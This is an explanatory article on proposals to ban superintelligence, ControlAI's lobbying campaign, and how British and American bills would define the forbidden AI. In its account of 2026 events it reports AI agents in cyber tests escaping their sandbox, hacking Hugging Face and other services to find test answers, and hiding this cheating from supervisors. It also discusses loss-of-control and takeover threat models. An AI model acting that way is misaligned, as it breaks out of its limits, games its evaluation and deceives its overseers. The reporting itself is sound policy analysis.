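# Proposals to Ban Frontier AI, ControlAI's Campaign, and the Objections to Them

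## What is being banned, and why do some people want a ban?

Campaigners and legislators who want to ban frontier AI propose a law or treaty that would forbid anyone to develop artificial intelligence beyond a certain level. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The best-known American companies doing this work are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most of the proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, and some of the research that leads towards it. Nobody has built superintelligence yet. Most of the proposals would leave ordinary AI products alone.

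Proposals differ on which AI systems to ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, an American bill of 2026 also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. In American federal documents, the phrase "super intelligence" may refer to any AI at all. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents.

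Nobody can measure a system's intelligence before it exists, so many proposals use training compute, which engineers can estimate in advance. Developers train a modern AI model by running a procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on its data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule might apply, for example, to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to do that many, but developers can finish in weeks or months by running thousands of specialised chips at once.

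Four organisations come up often in this debate. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, drafts bills against superintelligence and asks legislators to adopt them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that has worried about controlling advanced AI since the 2000s, has drafted a treaty to stop its development worldwide. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, organised the best-known public call for a prohibition. PauseAI is a grassroots movement whose volunteers protest and lobby for an international pause.

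### Prohibition, pause, licensing and pacing

Imagine a company, Larkspur, that sells a popular chatbot and now plans a successor able to do most of Larkspur's own research.

Under a prohibition that covers the successor, Larkspur may not build it unless legislators change the law. The company cannot apply for permission, and the prohibition has no end date. Larkspur can still sell the chatbot. Under a pause, Larkspur stops work on the successor but keeps its staff, chips and plans, and resumes once stated conditions are met, such as a new regulator publishing safety rules.

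Under a licensing system, Larkspur would submit the successor to an official for testing and could sell it only if it passed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants frontier models to undergo rigorous tests and audits, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short. A licence of this kind restricts only release, so Larkspur could still train the successor and use it inside the company.

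Under pacing, Larkspur still trains the successor, but more slowly, taking the time to finish its safety work at each stage and letting outsiders check that it has done so. Amodei, who popularized the term among company heads with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Real proposals mix these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Larkspur's successor might fall under either part, depending on how capable it was.

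### From open letters to bills

The demand for a ban grew out of milder ones. In March 2023 FLI called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful systems. Later that year researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which named no policy but said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

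The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The launch made news largely because of who had signed, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only if two conditions were both met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no test for either condition, so it is unclear how many scientists would have to agree, or whether a poll would be enough to show buy-in or a vote would be needed.

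The prohibition is close to a pause because it has conditions for ending, though it could last for decades. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, told FLI that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Other signatories do want a ban, and the wording is compatible with both positions.

The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and five Nobel laureates. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which reported the launch, counted over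 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

On the same day, FLI released an American poll in which 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, which would include people with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is a better guide to public opinion, though FLI has a stake in the result.

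In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the tests in an isolated environment with limited internet access. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. They exploited a series of software flaws to reach the open web, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, and a 37-page report followed in August. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* quotes OpenAI's term for the behaviour, "reward hacking", which means getting the score without doing the task as its designers intended. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents took part, and that they tried to hide the cheating while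 acknowledging to one another that it went against what their supervisors had asked. OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also broken into four other services.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models did not have to break out of a sealed environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The rate of incidents was low, but Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Meta reported a similar case, which also followed an error in setting up a test.

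Some security experts think the word "rogue", which many headlines used, is wrong. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says that OpenAI's agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated to do it. That seems a fair description, but it offers limited reassurance, because the campaigners' case requires only that a machine pursue an assigned goal by means its makers did not intend and could not prevent. That happened here on a small scale. Nobody has evidence on whether a much more capable system would behave the same way. The incidents also show a weakness in one of the policies above, a licence that covers only release, which would not have applied because they all took place during testing.

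Opinion inside the companies had already begun to shift. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of its code and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research if needed. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

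In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September. He argued for pacing because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed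 to the first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. All this took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The second step is harder than the first because nobody knows whether antitrust enforcers would let rivals agree to slow down together. The Business Times raised this doubt immediately in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

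The governments that matter most did not support a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that Trump refused one and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September, the White House instead offered an accord with six companies, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits the speed of development.

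Some legislators in the US and Britain were already seeking a ban when the company heads proposed slowing down. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, citing the summer's incidents, and on 8 September Alex Sobel MP introduced a British bill that ControlAI promotes. Both bills preceded Amodei's essay.

### The argument for a ban

Campaigners put the case in many ways, but most versions come down to this:

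1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to control it.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone, wherever its makers built it.
4. Competing companies and countries will not hold back voluntarily.
5. Therefore governments must forbid its development everywhere.

Premise 1 has support well beyond the campaigners. FLI reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, and the employees who signed the July letter wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. People who doubt the premise tend to regard such claims as a sales pitch, since calling a product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive is about to sell shares, as Amodei was in September, but it applies less well to Coxon, who gave up the work.

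Premise 2 draws the most serious dispute, and Amodei is an especially important opponent because he accepts so much of the rest of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This does not strictly contradict the premise, since something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. Amodei himself warns that self-improving AI could outrun our ability to understand and control it. But he thinks people learn to make AI safe by building it. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On that view, one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of a ban want people to know how to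 make more capable systems safe before building them. They can point out that if people learn only by building ever more capable systems, they may build one that nobody can switch off before they have learned enough.

Estimates of the risk do little to settle this. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate was 5 percent for outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the survey predates today's AI agents. Coxon reported that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is not a probability. The estimates cover different outcomes and rest on personal judgement, so averaging them would be a mistake. They do show that many people close to the work do not regard the danger as negligible.

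Premise 3 depends on premise 2. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little whose laboratory builds it, and the first country to build it gains nothing. Miotti makes this point in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that such systems could overpower any government, including America's. If the builder can control it, superintelligence is the greatest strategic advantage a country could gain. Trump was assuming this when he said at the signing of the accord, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Amodei fears both loss of control and authoritarian states building superintelligence first.

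Almost nobody in the industry contests premise 4 outright. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei's partial answer is what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. Altman's prompt promise on evaluators is an example of this working. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress, and Amodei's November essay too calls for legislation that would include limits on speed.

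Most of the informed opposition is to the step from these premises to the conclusion. Someone could accept all four premises and infer only that governments need to impose binding rules of some kind. To justify a ban, a campaigner also has to show that pacing and licensing would fail, and that a worldwide ban could hold without doing more harm than it prevents. Miotti asserts that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is too strong, because extra time would mitigate the threat a great deal if people used it to learn how to control the systems. A better version of his argument is that pacing alone doesn't require developers to stop if the time runs out and the problem is still unsolved.

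Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might go ahead anyway and the world would miss out on great benefits in medicine and elsewhere. Miotti replies that a ban could start without every country or a global regulator. Under this plan, a coalition of powerful states would forbid superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries one by one, and use the West's control over advanced chips to deter anyone who tried to build it.

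## What does ControlAI want, and how does it campaign?

Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. By mid-2024 it had run three short campaigns: one around the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, one on the European Union's AI Act, and one against deepfakes (AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people). Gabriel Alfour, who devised much of the group's later strategy, has said that it took on short campaigns to start bringing in funding. Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has worked only on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

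In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour defend this narrow focus ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). They expect countries to lose economic and military advantages under a ban, and they think politicians will settle for half-measures unless they believe that everyone's survival is at stake. They therefore count it as a failure when their own staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. They cite the environmental movement as a warning, because they think it took up so many loosely related causes that it came to oppose nuclear power.

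Connor Leahy runs ControlAI's American work from Washington. He and Alfour had earlier founded Conjecture, a London company that researches how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Venture capitalists and technology investors funded Conjecture.

ControlAI is a non-profit company in Britain. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for groups that campaign on public policy. These groups can lobby freely and do not have to publish their donors' names. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as its main source of income. In April 2026 the group was asking for gifts of $100,000 or more and had no way to accept small ones, although it hopes to lead a mass movement.

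### A Narrow Path

In October 2024, Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, the plan behind ControlAI's later proposals. It assumes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and sets out, in three phases, what governments would have to do about it.

The Safety phase consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately. Together they should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. For that to work, the plan requires four conditions to hold:

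1. No AI improves other AI.
2. No AI can break out of the environment its operators put it in.
3. No AI is "unbounded", meaning roughly that its makers cannot show in advance what it will and won't do.
4. No AI has enough general intelligence to reach a superhuman level across general tasks.

The first condition rules out recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents violated the second when they reached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Today's chatbots would have trouble meeting the third, because developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. The fourth guards against dangerous abilities that the other three miss.

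ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists four national policies that would put this into effect. Governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence. They would also prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking. Companies would have to demonstrate that an AI will not use a forbidden capability before they run it, and they would need a licence to develop advanced AI. These requirements are much stricter than the licence Amodei proposed, which applies at release. Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot company, would need permission before it trained the successor. Before running the successor, even internally, it would have to show that the system will not use a forbidden capability.

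An early critic of the plan considered its conditions fairly burdensome and expected the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular. The burden has since grown. In 2024, a rule against AI improving AI would have restricted a modest part of the industry's work. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid the company's daily operations.

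The Stability phase addresses the problem that rival countries can ignore national laws. It requires restrictions that survive both geopolitical rivalry and secret projects by states or private groups. The plan proposes lasting international institutions to oversee AI development. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti also discussed monitoring training runs and what countries would gain by cooperating.

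In the Flourishing phase, scientists would work on how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control. They would need a science of intelligence and a metrology, or system of measurement, for it. Engineers can calculate how much load a bridge will bear before building it, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will be able to do. The plan calls for them to have one before they go further.

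Asked what ControlAI would do after winning, Miotti wrote that the group does not know whether its later work should include finding ways to develop superintelligence safely. In either case, a global ban would have to come first. ControlAI has not promised that the ban would end, but it has not ruled out lifting it.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's campaign method, which dates from 2025, starts with designing policies against superintelligence and its precursors. The group then briefs every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each to take a public position. Anyone may follow the same plan without joining ControlAI.

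The method is based on how Miotti and colleagues think governments come to act. The executive negotiates treaties, but in their view ministers and officials rarely take bold positions unprompted, and respond to legislators, the news, voters and even their own families. They think the obstacle to a ban is that most of these people have never heard the argument. ControlAI had held over 300 meetings with lawmakers by April 2026, and in most of them the lawmaker was hearing extinction risk explained for the first time.

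ControlAI runs its outreach like a sales operation. Staff write to legislators without an introduction, brief them, and end the briefing by asking them to sign a statement. They later ask supporters to give a speech or write an article that mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. Staff track the share who move from each stage to the next. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate can be given one of these numbers and told to "make it go up".

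The British statement is milder than the plan behind it and does not ask for a ban. Its signatories note that experts and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

ControlAI also campaigns among the public. By April 2026 it had 180,000 email subscribers, and 30,000 people had used its website to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages. It pays popular video makers to cover the subject because its own channel has few viewers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

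### The American draft bill

In September 2026, Miotti wrote that ControlAI had spent recent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligent AI but let other AI development continue, for defence and economic competitiveness.

Larkspur could therefore keep improving its chatbot, which a general pause on frontier development would not allow. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, adds a pause to its ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause, and the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

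ControlAI's version is easier to offer to Republicans who worry about China. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that any country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, because a system nobody can control threatens that country's own government too. For precursors such as computing power and today's AI models, they want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Armies, scientists and businesses depend on these precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself.

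For the same reason, they oppose a ban on new American data centres, which some other critics of AI support. They call such a ban unilateral disarmament and doubt it would work, since companies could build abroad or get more out of their existing data centres. To show how much efficiency can improve, they cite an estimate that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, one of its early language models, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train.

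That figure is also a problem for ControlAI, because a ban on superintelligence becomes harder to police if better methods keep making training cheaper. Miotti (2026) accepts this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, warns that within a few years the necessary resources could be too small to monitor, and treats this as a reason to act quickly.

Leahy and Alfour's position is also hard to square with the 2025 plan, which called on each country to immediately prohibit automated AI research and hacking capabilities at home. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would restrict precursors too. One could reconcile the positions by saying that a country should unilaterally give up certain dangerous capabilities but keep its chips and data centres. But automated research is also useful for building ordinary products, so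 the distinction is not clear-cut.

In practice, a ban would also differ less from a slowdown than Miotti suggests. In their funding appeal, Miotti and colleagues concede that an international ban would at a minimum mean "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI". A senator who is told that the bill would not affect competitiveness should also be told about this slowdown.

### What the campaign has achieved

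ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, and more than 20 had signed the statement within three months. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* put the total above 110 and credited the campaign with prompting two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and the other on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026.

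ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still reported "over 125" British supporters in August, so recruitment seems to have slowed. The supporters it names include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. It also reports more than 30 Canadian supporters, and says the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States since November 2024.

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The Canadian Parliament later held several hearings on AI risk, at which Miotti, Leahy and representatives of MIRI and FLI testified.

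Progress in Washington has been slower. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. By April 2026, it had met 18 of the 535 members in person.

Miotti and colleagues want to expand the campaign with a budget of about $50 million a year, though they say the right figure could be from $30 million to $80 million. The money would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, a team the size of the current British one in every G7 country, and $16 million of advertising. They put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10 percent on that budget and about 30 percent on $500 million.

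The authors admit that these probabilities are "mostly" gut feeling. They list six things that have to go right, including that superintelligence becomes a top-ten political issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and that the resulting ban either includes China or is strong enough to deter it. For the overall chance to reach 10 percent, the six would need to average about 68 percent each, given that the earlier ones had come true, and that looks generous for the last one.

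They also argue that they can win with less money than most political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die. Their opponents do not want to die either, but Amodei and others dispute that superintelligence has to be uncontrollable, and a campaign can lose that argument to a better-funded opponent. Miotti notes that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

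### How it compares with other campaigns

In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. They compared ControlAI's recruitment of British lawmakers with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political context. For each, they recorded the number of supporters, the time taken, the staff involved and the campaign's initial advantages.

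Two of the eight are poor comparisons because they did not mainly recruit national lawmakers. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign sought pledges from local councillors, and Greenpeace sought them from voters. The other six appear below with ControlAI.

| Campaign (year begun) | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Signed the statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | About 3 |
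| Zero Hour (2020) | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (2005) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Endorsed broad principles | Over 130 at peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
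| Results UK (1986) | Joined parliamentary groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |

The evaluators conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient they found. About 48.5 percent of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed. They also stress that every other campaign started with an issue the public already knew. The People's Pledge, for instance, had a sympathetic press, a wealthy chairman and 61 percent public support for a referendum before it launched.

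The result depends heavily on who counts as a lawmaker. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and roughly half of the remaining 93 are in the House of Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or three a month. Zero Hour also recruited about three MPs a month, the People's Pledge about seven and the Big Ask almost ten. Counting only MPs, ControlAI's record is still respectable for three people with no contacts, but it no longer stands out.

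The novelty of the issue may have helped the campaign as well as hindered it. An MP who signs a statement on a new subject annoys few constituents and breaks no party line, whereas Conservatives who wanted an EU referendum had to defy their own leaders.

The evaluators disclose their ties to ControlAI. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but this does not follow from a comparison of how fast campaigns collect signatures.

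### Does a signature predict a vote?

The evidence that it does is thin. One sceptic picked five MPs at random from the list and searched for what they had said about AI. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the sceptic found nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised AI images and the climate impact of data centres. The sceptic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of AI chatbots in February 2026, when 35 had signed ControlAI's statement. Five is a small sample, but ControlAI's own figures suggest something similar. In April 2026 it had 120 British supporters and had recorded 21 public declarations by lawmakers it had briefed. Even if each declaration came from a different supporter, only about one in six had spoken publicly.

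Some supporters have done more than sign the original statement. In March 2026 Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors, including ControlAI supporters from both main parties, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The best evidence is Miotti's report that in September, three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians publicly urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt ControlAI's bill. They were asking for a ban, which the statement does not call for.

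However, a British government with a majority usually decides what becomes law, and ControlAI has mostly recruited people outside government. The evaluators found that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Out-Law News notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. Support from backbenchers can still matter, as the Big Ask campaign showed. Its 412 signatures were not binding, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. The campaign also had a coalition of over 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers behind it, which is more public pressure than ControlAI has yet built in Britain.

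### The quarrel over candour

Alfour thinks other AI safety groups should have been doing this work for years. He argues that many of their staff privately fear extinction but talk to politicians about safer-sounding subjects because they want to seem respectable. Before the British campaign, policy experts told ControlAI that legislators would not listen to talk of extinction, and Alfour takes the signatures as proof that they were wrong. He blames this reluctance to discuss extinction on what he calls "the Spectre", a habit of always finding a reason to do something other than tell people plainly about the danger. He traces the habit to fear, over-clever planning and close ties to AI companies. He considers it dishonest for people who work in AI policy and believe in extinction risk not to make that belief abundantly clear.

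His critics reply that he has shown much less than he claims. ControlAI's results may disprove the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen, but they do not show that briefings achieve more than testing AI models or building up government safety institutes. In the speech the sceptic found, Lake relied on experiments by Apollo, one of the testing groups whose approach Alfour criticises. Another critic defended a division of labour, in which physicists study how AI models work, economists study their effects, and people who are good at talking to politicians do that. The critics have the stronger case here, because the 2026 evaluation compared ControlAI with climate and Europe campaigns and so does not show whether testing or technical research would have been a better use of the money.

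Some critics also accuse ControlAI itself of dishonesty. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. He has also accused the group's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive". Alfour and Miotti reject this. Miotti and colleagues describe the deepfake campaign as sincere, and Miotti points to public statements on extinction, including his 2023 article in TIME and Leahy's address in the House of Lords that September. These statements show that the leaders were not hiding their main concern, but they don't establish the motive for the deepfake campaign.

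Another objection is that warning politicians about superintelligence could make things worse. Fear of AI helped persuade the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to build it themselves, and politicians who learn how powerful superintelligence might be could decide that their country needs it first. ControlAI replies that the founders acted as entrepreneurs and researchers usually do, whereas democratic decisions involve many people, which should favour caution once people understand that nobody would control superintelligence. This reply depends on politicians accepting that superintelligence would be uncontrollable as well as powerful, because those who believe only that it would be powerful have a reason to race to build it.

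## How would a law define the AI it forbids?

A ban on superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built. The description must let developers tell whether a project is legal before they start it, and let courts apply it to evidence afterwards. Drafters can define the forbidden AI by the harm it could do, by its ability compared with people's, by the dangerous skills and methods that come before it, or by the compute used to train it. The British and American bills of 2026 each combine several of these.

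### Outcome: the power to defeat a government

The British bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could cause. Under section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage" to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. They do not include Parliament or the courts, so a system that could subvert only the courts would not meet the definition.

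Section 3 defines superintelligence without mentioning intelligence, so a narrow system that could disable Britain's military communications might legally qualify, while a system that outperformed every mathematician but posed no threat to the state would not. Conventional software falls outside the definition because section 2 limits AI to systems that can adapt their behaviour in ways "not fully specified in advance" by their developers.

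One of the two alternative definitions in the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is an outcome definition. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The power to overthrow one government would apparently be enough, because the sponsors' press release, available as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds "including by overthrowing the federal government". Without that phrase, the bar would sound far higher than defeating the British police.

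Some campaigners would define the AI they want to ban by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A year before either bill appeared, the lawyer Hernández (2025) argued on LessWrong, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, that such a law could not be enforced until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as a person at most tasks.) Other laws can be enforced before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law punishes anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

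The British bill avoids the literal objection by using the word "can", so section 3 covers a system that is able to do the damage, whether or not it has done any. But the bill still gives developers too little guidance. Larkspur cannot find out before training its successor model whether that model will be able to defeat the British army, and it could hardly test this afterwards. Two experts who agreed on every measurement of the model might still disagree about whether it could bring down a government.

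ControlAI's answer is that the bill does not rely on section 3 alone but also forbids specific kinds of work that lead towards superintelligence. Hernández had asked for this, suggesting that a law should name capabilities such as autonomous replication, large-scale resource gathering and systematic deception. Section 3 therefore mostly states the law's purpose, and a developer would look to the sections on precursor work to find out what is illegal.

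### Comparison with people

The American bill's other alternative compares AI with human beings, and its wording changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to forbid AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release introducing the bill on 23 September instead described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". MeriTalk described the bill as covering AI that merely matches people, which fits the earlier wording.

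The change narrows the ban considerably. A system exactly as good as a competent accountant, lawyer and programmer would fit the September summary but not the later definition.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare the AI with. The definition that Hardin reported is clearer, since it requires the AI to outperform all humans. Today's best models may already qualify if the American comparison is with a typical adult, because they beat most people at most written intellectual work, but no current model qualifies if it is with the best specialist in each field. The result also depends on how domains are counted, since someone who treats law as one domain and someone who divides it into forty specialties could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

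Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had put a more elaborate definition before the U.S. Congress in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their superintelligence must have all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks".
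- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The definition also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to have all three, so a developer could not avoid it by switching one off. The sponsors of the American ban used a similar phrase in their early summary.

Requiring all three characteristics makes the Hawley–Blumenthal definition narrower than a bare comparison with people. A model that beat everyone at everything but could not change itself would fall outside it. "Potentially" and "plausibly" are loose words, but this matters less because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It requires companies to submit their largest models for government testing, and asks the Secretary of Energy to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, including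 nationalisation. An error in the definition would lead to a misdirected report, while under the Sanders–Casar bill it could contribute to a prison sentence.

### Precursors in the British bill

The British bill sorts precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently.

Under section 4 of the bill, a resource is something measurable that developers need to build superintelligence. The minister must list compute as a resource. The bill defines compute as the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI, which differs from training compute, and it sets no numerical limit on either. Companies could keep using chips, but the largest suppliers would have to record who gets them and why.

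Section 5 requires the minister to list four skills:

- breaking into computer systems;
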